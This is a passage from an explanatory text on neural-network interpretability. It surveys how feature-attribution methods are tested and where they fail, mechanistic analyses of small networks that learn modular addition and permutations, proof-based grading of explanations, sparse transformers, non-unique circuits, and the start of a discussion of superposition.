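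SHAP estimates Shapley values. Twenty features form about a million groups, so programs usually try only a sample. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) describes the basic procedure. For each sampled group, the program replaces the values of the left-out features with values from randomly chosen cases in the data. It then averages the scored feature's effect over all the sampled groups. KernelSHAP, a popular version, computes all the scores at once by fitting a weighted linear formula to the predictions for the sampled groups.

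Shapley values for a linear model can be calculated without sampling, and *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) computes them exactly for one with 32,768 inputs.

### Choices that change the answer

The thermometer network from earlier computes $|x_1-x_2|-1$, which is 1 at (3, 1). Integrated gradients explains this output differently for each baseline:

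| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| (3, 3) | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 6) | 5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

Each row correctly divides up the difference from its own baseline. In the last row, however, $x_1$ has a negative score even though raising it from 3 would raise the output. The score is negative because the path from (0, 6) starts in the region where $x_1$ has a weight of −1 and spends three quarters of its length there. In a linear model, a reader can convert scores from one baseline to another because the weights never change.

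LIME's answer depends on how far the altered copies are from the original. Suppose we keep $x_1$ at 3, vary $x_2$ around 1, and weight all copies equally. If $x_2$ ranges from −1 to 3, LIME gives the exact slope, −1. If it ranges from −3 to 5, some copies fall in the other region and the slope becomes −0.69.

LIME and KernelSHAP also give somewhat different answers each time they run, because they use random samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) drew attention to this in LIME, and Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured it for both methods. Patel's model was a random forest of 200 decision trees that predicted from census data whether 120 people earned over $50,000. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP when only the random numbers changed. The two methods used different amounts of computation, so the ratio applies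 only to these settings. The model was not a deep network, but both methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they would have the same kind of noise on a deep network.

Patel also rounded people's ages into a few groups before giving them to the model. Depending on the grouping, 45 to 94 percent of people got a clearly different SHAP score for age while their predicted class stayed the same. Some of this change is legitimate because the model received a different age. The order of the features hardly changed, so a ranking may be safer to report than the scores.

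### Scrambling the network

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing an image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

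The plain gradient changed a great deal, and so did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which calculates a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, hardly changed, even when every layer was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no learning.

After much of the network had been randomized, the integrated gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the scores were no longer related to the original signs. Someone who only looked at the maps would have thought the explanation was intact.

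Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using this test to rank methods. They prove that pure noise gets an excellent score, because two random maps have nothing in common. A faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. For example, if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay dark in the map. This objection doesn't apply to a map that stays the same when all the layers are random.

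The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation picked out the right object and passed. Failing the test is therefore a reason to doubt a method on a particular task, but passing is only weak evidence that the map is right.

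### Planting the answer in the data

Researchers can also create data in which they know the relevant features. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated cases with 20 features, only five or six of which affected the label, and trained a network with four hidden layers on them. The table shows the percentage of the truly most important features that each method ranked at the top. A random ranking would get 25 percent on the first two tasks and 30 percent on the third.

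| Method | Linear rule | Curved rule | Rule with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92 | 42 | 37 |
| SHAP | 80 | 52 | 48 |
| Integrated gradients | 69 | 44 | 46 |
| Gradient × input | 64 | 44 | 47 |
| AGOP-IxG | 90 | 51 | 52 |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, keeps only the parts of the gradient that lie in directions in which the network's output often varies across the training data. As we would expect from a method that fits a straight line, LIME was the best method when the rule was linear and the worst on both other tasks, where it gave over 60 percent of its total score to features with no true contribution.

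The drop in scores from the first column to the others probably makes the methods look worse than they are. In the harder tasks, the score for any one class depends on only two to four features, so the "correct" top five or six must include some that contribute nothing, and even a perfect method would lose points for these. The benchmark also judges explanations against the rule that produced the labels, but a network can reach the right label by a different calculation. Comparisons within a column are more reliable, and they show that no method does well on the harder tasks.

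In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added a watermark to photographs of cats and dogs and trained three groups of networks. In the first group's training data, the watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, so it helped to tell them apart. In the second group's data it appeared equally often on both animals, and in the third group's it never appeared. The first group relied on the watermark. Its networks ranked a random dog picture above a random cat picture 92 percent of the time when the watermark was informative, but only 79 percent when it was not.

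The five attribution methods, which included integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, barely reflected this difference. They gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three groups of networks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained only 2 to 3 percent. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, some methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, although the networks were equally accurate.

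Some of the importance these methods give the watermark may still be correct, in that its pixels entered the calculation. The networks that had never seen a watermark became less accurate when it appeared mostly on dogs, so it evidently affected their outputs. A network that has learned to subtract an irrelevant watermark also uses those pixels, as in the earlier example of a suppressor variable. But a developer can't tell from such a map whether a network has learned to classify images by the watermark.

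### Removing the top-ranked features

If a method has found the features that matter most, removing them should change the prediction a lot. Binder and colleagues replaced parts of images with blurred copies, beginning with the parts that each method ranked highest. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the neurons at each layer. For Guided Backpropagation, this was the reverse of its result when the weights were scrambled.

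A network's output may also change on a partly blurred image because the network wasn't trained on images like it. The ROAR test (remove and retrain) avoids this problem by training a new network on data without the top-ranked features and measuring how much accuracy drops. In Katakam's experiments with income and credit-card data, the five methods differed by only about 2 percent on this test. LIME did best on the credit-card data, despite its poor results on planted rules, and AGOP-IxG did worst on the income data.

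These results provide little evidence about how well a method explains a single prediction. ROAR averages the scores over all cases and removes the same features from every case, so a method can do well by finding the features that usually matter. ROAR also tests a retrained network, not the one that made the prediction.

### Comparing methods on the same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six methods to the same predictions. One of their networks used seven facts about criminal defendants to predict a risk score. In 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these facts were negatively correlated for several defendants, so facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words in the same positions.

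For images, the size of the features made a large difference to how closely the methods agreed. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

The methods also disagreed about logistic regression, though about as much as they did about the network, or less. Some of the methods can disagree even on a model this simple because they measure different things, as in the earlier example of two investments, where one had contributed more money and the other offered a better return on the next dollar. In the study, the plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. A user can see where the difference comes from by looking at the weights of a logistic regression, but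 with a network it is hard to tell whether two methods measure different things or one of them is wrong.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements between methods. In a separate online study, 86 percent of responses described either an arbitrary way of settling them, such as picking a favourite method, or no way at all. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is faithful, so looking for a majority wouldn't solve the problem.

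Explanations can disagree without the methods being at fault. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP can give different scores for different models that make the same predictions. The scores should differ if the models reach those predictions in different ways.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Better software might fix sampling noise, but some of the difficulty would remain even with exact scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who sees the score of one feature and wants to know how the model would respond if that feature changed somewhat. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

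- The method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on the baseline data.
- The method is linear, meaning that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that some of the baseline data lie outside the range of changes the person is asking about. The family of models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with different straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

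A case with one feature shows the idea of the proof. Suppose two models score loan applicants by income, in some unit, with a baseline of 0:

$$f_A(x)=0.4x,\qquad f_B(x)=0.75x-1.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4)$$

Models A and B both give 0 at the baseline and 2 at an income of 5, so any complete method gives income a score of 2 in both. But at an income of 5, each additional unit raises model A's output by 0.4 and lowers model B's by 1. Model B's output rises to 3 at an income of 4 and then falls. The score measures only the total change from the baseline, so it can't show whether the output is rising or falling at 5.

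Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair of models exists for any two local behaviours and any score. If a rule for reading scores correctly labels each falling model with a probability of at least 90 percent, it also labels some rising model as falling with a probability of at least 90 percent. Someone who ignored the score and said "falling" 90 percent of the time would do just as well.

Logistic regression avoids this problem because every logistic regression model is linear on the log-odds scale. If income is 5 units above its baseline and has a score of 2, its weight must be 0.4 for every input. The weight can't be worked out from the score only when a feature equals its baseline. For example, the diabetes patient with an average BMI got a score of 0 for BMI, although its weight was 1.2.

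Even a small departure from linearity can make a complete and linear score unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues also study the models $ax^n-x$, where $n$ is fixed and $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution. This family is too simple for their main theorem to apply, but for suitable baselines the score has the wrong sign in at least a quarter of the models.

Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. This is inaccurate, since SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements. The theorem shows that meeting them doesn't let users infer how the model behaves near the input. It doesn't cover the plain gradient or LIME. It also concerns the worst case, so training might produce networks for which the scores are more informative.

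Bilodeau and colleagues tested how well explanation methods predict whether raising a feature would raise a trained network's output, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

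### Starting from the question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first, then choosing a method to answer it. For very small changes to the input, the gradient is reliable by definition. For larger changes, the user can change the input and run the model again. For example, an applicant can find out whether a higher income would help from a few such runs, without an attribution method.

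The number of random trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether changing a feature by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent. By the formula in the paper, five trials detect this with a probability of over 90 percent for one feature. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, it takes roughly 20,000 trials. Because of this growth, the approach can't cover all the pixels of a photograph.

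Repeated runs also test only the changes that someone thought to try. An attribution method scores every feature, which may suggest which ones to test. This seems a reasonable use of the scores, as long as the user then changes those features to check. The scores are much less suitable as the final explanation that a bank or hospital gives to a person.

### Networks that supply their own linear formula

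Instead of explaining a finished network, researchers can build one whose last step is a readable sum. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call their version a PiNet. It computes

$$y=a+\sum_j \pi_j(x)\,z_j$$

where the $z_j$ are features that people can understand, often the inputs themselves, and a deep network calculates a new weight $\pi_j(x)$ for each of them on every input. For a yes-or-no question, $y$ can be the log-odds. The explanation is then exactly the sum that produced the prediction, as in logistic regression, and there is no baseline or sampling to choose.

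Weights can add up exactly to a network's prediction without explaining it. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to decide whether an image of simple shapes contained a triangle. When the final stage was poorly designed, the networks were very accurate, but their weights looked like random dots. The networks had computed the answer in their hidden layers and then produced arbitrary weights that added up to it.

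The weights did pick out the triangles when the final stage mirrored the structure of the earlier layers, although the training labels only indicated whether an image contained a triangle. PiNets with this final stage needed further training techniques to match Grad-CAM when both used the best possible cutoff for deciding which pixels to mark. Finding that cutoff requires knowing the right answer, and without it the PiNets tended to do better than Grad-CAM. Showing them 25 images with the triangles marked made their maps nearly perfect.

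Averaging several PiNets gives another PiNet, because one can average their weights. This avoids the difficulty with ensembles of linear models that vote.

Lobet and Chiaromonte also trained a PiNet to estimate the flooded area in satellite images. In this version, each weight is a pixel's estimated probability of being water, and the prediction is the sum of these weights. The network learned only from the total flooded area in each image, yet its map gave flooded pixels an average water score of 0.80, compared with 0.90 for a network trained on hand-drawn maps. A reader can compare the map with the photograph to see which pixels the network counted wrongly. This is probably the best case for the approach, because the total is a sum of parts that people can recognise.

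In other tasks, the weights are harder to use than those of logistic regression. Suppose a model with one input computes its weight as $6-x$, so that $y=(6-x)\,x$. At $x=4$, the model uses a weight of exactly 2 and the output is 8. From this positive weight, a reader would expect raising $x$ to 5 to increase the output to 10, but the weight falls to 1 and the output falls to 5.

A PiNet's prediction for a single case is a weighted sum that can be read like a logistic regression. But a deep network computes the weights, and they apply only to that case, so the user has to run the whole network again to find out what would happen if one input changed.

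## Networks whose whole algorithm has been worked out

Researchers have worked out the entire computation of a few small networks, not only the part behind a single prediction. These networks perform exact mathematical tasks with a limited number of possible inputs, so researchers can check an explanation against every input.

### Addition as rotation

Addition modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. The count returns to 0 when it reaches 113, so 50 + 80 = 130 becomes 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and about 227,000 parameters. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Its answer is the one with the highest score. Training used only 30 percent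 of the 12,769 possible pairs, but the finished network answers nearly all the others correctly.

The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 50 comes after 49. It learns a list of 128 values for each symbol. Nanda and colleagues found that as the number goes from 0 to 112, these values rise and fall like a mixture of cosines and sines that each complete a whole number of cycles. Only five frequencies matter for the output: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles.

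A cosine and a sine of the same frequency give a position on a circle. At frequency 14, going from one number to the next moves the position by 14/113 of a turn. The number 50 is therefore at 700/113 turns, which is six full turns and 22/113 of another, or 70 degrees. The number 80 is at nine full turns and 103/113 of another, or 328 degrees. Adding the two angles gives one full turn and 12/113 of another, or 38 degrees. The number 17 is at the same position, since 14 × 17 = 238, and 238/113 turns is two full turns and 12/113 of another. Adding 113 to any number adds 14 full turns and leaves its position unchanged, so adding the angles of two numbers gives the position of their sum modulo 113.

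The network has the cosines and sines of the angles, not the angles themselves, so to add two angles it has to multiply:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here $w$ is the angle of one step, $2\pi\times14/113$. For 50 and 80, the right-hand side is 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) = 0.79, the cosine of 38 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine. The attention heads and ReLU neurons carry out these multiplications approximately. The last step compares the resulting angle with the angle of each candidate answer $c$ and gives the candidate a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

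With one frequency, some wrong answers come very close. At frequency 14, the number 25 is only 3 degrees away from 17 and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from all five frequencies. The table shows the result for 50 + 80 if each frequency counts equally (in the real network, some count more than others):

| Candidate answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
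| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

All five waves peak together only at the right answer. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 33 and 1, reach about half its score. The scores depend only on how far $c$ is from the right answer, so the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong score is the same for every pair.

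### The evidence from weights, activations and ablation

Any correct method of addition would produce the right answers, so the evidence for this one has to come from inside the network.

Nanda and colleagues began with the weights that lead from the ReLU neurons to the scores. Cosines and sines at the five frequencies reproduce this table of weights with an error below 0.55 percent of its size. These ten waves also define ten directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, along which $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ explain 93 to 98 percent of the variation in the activations. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula with a single frequency explains over 85 percent of the variation. The sum of five cosines explains 95 percent of the variation in all 1.4 million scores.

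The researchers then tested the account by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by 70 percent, so the part of the scores that the formula doesn't explain seems to be mostly noise. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same score.

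The explanation also helped show why the network suddenly succeeded on new pairs after about 10,000 passes through the data, having first memorised its training pairs and failed on the rest. This delayed success is called grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the rotation method had been growing since about pass 1,400, although accuracy on new pairs didn't reflect this gradual progress. That accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers.

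### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks can learn the same task in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. They call the method of adding angles the clock. When they fixed the attention so it no longer depended on the input, they found a different method, which they call the pizza.

In the pizza method, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 3, 0 + 4 and 6 + 10 all give 4, and the midpoint of each pair is on the line through 2 and 8. So the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which pairs of ReLU neurons can easily compute, like the pair in the thermometer network.

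The method has trouble with pairs on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre, which is on every line. The score therefore contains an extra factor that shrinks towards zero for such pairs:

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention. The pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the scores, compared with 75 percent for the clock formula. With one circle the network was right 33 percent of the time, but with three it reached 91 percent, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

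Networks switched rather abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm when attention was made to depend more strongly on the input. Wider networks needed a stronger dependence to switch. The task and training data alone therefore don't determine which algorithm a network learns.

Only a minority of the networks in this experiment used either of the two algorithms that people can describe. By the researchers' strict criterion, 34 percent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers.

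### One account for all of them

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a description that covers the clock and pizza algorithms as well as networks without attention. They trained networks with one to four layers on many different moduli. In the first layer, nearly every neuron adds two waves of the same frequency, one in each of the inputs $a$ and $b$, so it is active only when the answer lies in certain ranges.

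McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. A network does something similar with overlapping bands instead of exact remainders. They prove that for randomly chosen frequencies, the number of frequencies needed to single out the answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their results from trained networks are consistent with this.

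Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm. They found the pizza algorithm's midpoints in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions captured over 99 percent of the variation in the summed inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency. After comparing hundreds of networks, they conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

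This conclusion concerns the middle of the computation and doesn't change Nanda and colleagues' description of the circles at the start or the cosine scores at the end. The outputs of Zhong's two networks also differed measurably, since the distance between the two inputs affected the scores much more in the pizza network. Whether these are two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm. A broad description like McCracken's applies to more networks, but we can't use it to predict which pairs of inputs will be difficult for a particular network.

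The midpoint account also raises the question of how neurons that only add waves can produce the product in the clock's formula. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, answer this for networks without attention. They trained a network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency and on a phase $\varphi$, the amount by which its waves are shifted. The shift in its output weights was twice the shift in its input weights. For the theory they mostly replace ReLU with squaring, so a neuron computes

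$$(\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi))^2$$

and contributes to the score of $c$ with a weight of $\cos(wc+2\varphi)$. Squaring produces the product, because $(u+v)^2=u^2+2uv+v^2$. It also produces unwanted terms that depend on $\varphi$. But the phases of the neurons are spread evenly around the circle, so most of these terms cancel when the network adds the neurons up. The average is

$$\tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c))+\tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c))$$

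The highest peak is at the right answer, but peaks half as high appear at $2a$ and $2b$. In a network for addition modulo 113, the inputs 50 and 80 would produce false peaks at 100 and 47. He and colleagues compare the cancellation to a majority vote among noisy neurons.

They also explain where the frequencies come from. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the one that starts largest and best aligned grows exponentially faster than the others. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive from the statistics of the training data why frequencies hardly affect each other as they grow. But some questions about this small task remain open. For example, McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer makes networks use a handful of frequencies instead of all of them.

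### A dispute about permutations

A second line of work uses networks that combine permutations, or reorderings of a set of objects. The network receives two permutations of five objects and must output the permutation that results from doing one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that these networks turn each permutation into a matrix (a square table of numbers) and multiply the matrices. Modular addition would be a special case in which the matrices are rotations. Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and found neurons that sort permutations into classes. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrix is a single number.

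The simplest classes are the even and odd permutations, which take an even or odd number of swaps. Combining an even one with an odd one gives an odd one. If $s$ and $t$ are 1 for an even input and −1 for an odd one, two neurons can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s)$. As in the thermometer network, one of them is on exactly when the inputs differ, which here means that the result is odd. Other neurons help to rule out that a given object ends up in a given position. There are 25 combinations of object and position, and ruling out the wrong ones identifies the result.

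Over 99 percent of the neurons at least partly sorted permutations into classes. Removing the others left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value even reduced the loss. We would expect this if neurons detect whether two quantities cancel, but the matrix account doesn't predict it.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. According to the paper, the network stores a set of points in space that the permutations rearrange, such as the four corners of a tetrahedron for permutations of four objects. Neurons built from such points show both of the earlier patterns. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the class account cannot fully describe,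 and the effects were in the same direction as before. Evidently, a wrong or incomplete explanation can pass such a test, although failing it can still refute an explanation.

### Grading an explanation by a proof

Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). If we understand a network, we should be able to prove how accurate it is with less work than running it on every input. In the cancer model, for instance, adding up a few weights was enough to show that some women can't score above 12 percent.

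Wu and colleagues applied the idea to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. For each network, a program used the explanation to build an idealised version. Because the explanation is symmetric, running this version once showed how far the right answer's score exceeds the others for all 14,400 pairs. The program then calculated how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the right answer's lead is larger than this difference, the real network must be right. A wrong explanation can weaken this guarantee but can't make it false.

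Running every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were 100 percent accurate. The proofs from Wu's explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 50.4 percent. Proofs from the class account could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 percent for any network.

The average guarantee was 50.4 percent, but about half of the networks got a guarantee near 100 percent and most of the others got 0. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 percent deviated from the explanation, for instance because some of the required combinations of points were missing. For the rest, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent. All 100 networks show the patterns from both earlier papers, so nobody could have told from those patterns that nearly half of the networks work in a way that has not been fully described.

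A poor guarantee is weaker evidence than a good one, because the program may have assumed the worst unnecessarily. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. A real network deviates from any tidy description in many small, patternless ways. These errors may largely cancel in practice, but a proof must cover the case where they all add up. They also compound from step to step, so the problem should get worse in deeper networks. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case.

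### Training with few connections

Researchers can try to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights have to be zero, so each part connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, they then pruned as much of the network as they could while keeping it able to do the task.

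The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits pruned from ordinary models with a similar loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. A circuit could match the model as accurately as the researchers wanted, but more accuracy required more connections.

Sparsity reduces capability. A network of a given size can store less when most of its weights are zero, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports only that such models retain some ability to model language. The 16-fold difference doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares models that predict text about equally well. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary one.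 This could let people study a capable model through its sparse counterpart, if the two work in the same way and don't merely produce similar outputs.

The 2026 paper examines single weights, which usually have no fixed meaning in an ordinary network. In the sparse models, including one trained on computer code, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had an explanation that passed the paper's two checks, a far higher fraction than in ordinary models. The paper's broader claim, that a large share of all weights have explanations, also counts the zero weights, which need no explanation because they do nothing.

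These results cover only parts of a model and chosen tasks. Readable circuits for a few simple behaviours still fall far short of describing everything the model does.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even a complete explanation that passes every test may not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) looked for alternatives in very small networks and found several circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit. It also found different algorithms that all got perfect scores on intervention tests, in which researchers change an internal quantity and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A given algorithm could be located equally well in several places in the network.

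For example, suppose a neuron is on whenever the sum of two whole numbers is even. The sum is even exactly when the difference is even, so no test on whole numbers can show which of the two the neuron computes. If a network contains two copies of a useful part, a circuit with either copy may work. Intervention tests also depend on how freely we may translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's quantities. If the translation can be as complicated as we like, it can do the computation itself and make almost any algorithm fit.

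One reply is that the alternatives may be harmless. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for circuits in openly available Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Varying the inputs for the same task produced circuits that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) noted that many circuits can implement one algorithm, just as many programs can sort a list.

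By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers make in their analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The two findings are compatible, since the earlier paper changed the inputs and this one changed the method. But the second is more worrying for anyone who has to rely on a published circuit, because a company could give a regulator one explanation of its model and another competent team could arrive at one that behaves differently.

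Whether non-uniqueness matters also depends on what the explanation is for. A compact proof stays valid if someone finds another proof of the same guarantee, and an engineer who wants to know which inputs a network will get wrong can use any account that predicts them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also avoids choosing between explanations, by estimating whether two models share an interpretation before anyone has found it. Uniqueness matters much more when the explanation is meant to give the actual reason for a model's decision, as with the hiring model that has a weight on sex.

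### Why large models are harder

The work on modular addition shows that a deep network can have an algorithm that people can write down, even though nobody designed it. The account of this algorithm is useful because it predicts what happens when someone removes a frequency, and which pairs of inputs will be difficult for a pizza network. It has to predict more than the answers, since anyone who can add modulo 113 could predict those without looking inside the network.

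The researchers had several advantages that they would not have with a large language model. They knew the correct answer for every input, and mathematicians had already developed the tools for the task, such as breaking a signal into waves. They could also run the network on all 12,769 pairs, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{50}$ possible ten-token inputs. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more and larger circuits. Stander and colleagues had similar advantages and still found it very hard to be confident in their conclusions.

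Automation may reduce the effort, but some of what a large model does probably has no short description. Before the network for addition modulo 113 learned to rotate, it had memorised about 3,800 answers, and a complete account of how it answered would have been little shorter than the list of those answers. A language model has to store a very large number of facts, such as the birthdays of famous people, that no rule can replace in the way that the rule for addition replaces a list of sums.

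## Whether the parts of large networks have describable roles

Before describing what each part of a large network does, a researcher has to decide what the parts are. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, proposing a role for each part, and testing the proposals. A logistic regression is already divided into parts, because each weight belongs to one measured input. In a deep network, the obvious parts are the weights and the neurons, but for several years most researchers in the field thought neither was suitable. In late 2026, some of them argued that rejecting neurons had been a mistake.

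### Why a neuron comes without a label

As Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains, we know exactly what arithmetic each neuron performs, but not why these operations together produce the network's behaviour. Training changes the weights only to improve the network's output, so a neuron need not represent anything people have a word for.

A network's outputs don't determine the size of a single weight. In the thermometer network, the first neuron computes ReLU($x_1-x_2$), and the score adds its output once. If we double both incoming weights and halve the outgoing one, we get ½ ReLU($2x_1-2x_2$), which equals the original output for every input. The weight on $x_1$ could be 1, 2 or 1,000 in networks that always produce the same outputs. In logistic regression, by contrast, changing a weight changes the prediction whenever its input isn't zero.

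Neurons are more promising. At any scale, this neuron is on exactly when the first reading exceeds the second. The non-linear step also acts on each neuron separately, which makes a neuron a more natural unit than, say, the sum of two neurons. In image networks, researchers have found neurons that respond to red, curves or dogs' snouts.

Researchers could not make sense of many other neurons. InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, has a neuron that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. Only 5,203 of the descriptions, or 1.7 percent, captured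 more than half of the variation in a neuron's activations, according to the forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*.

### How two neurons could hold three features

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more learned features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to keep track of three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two. To read a feature back, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by that feature's direction, adds up the products, and applies ReLU:

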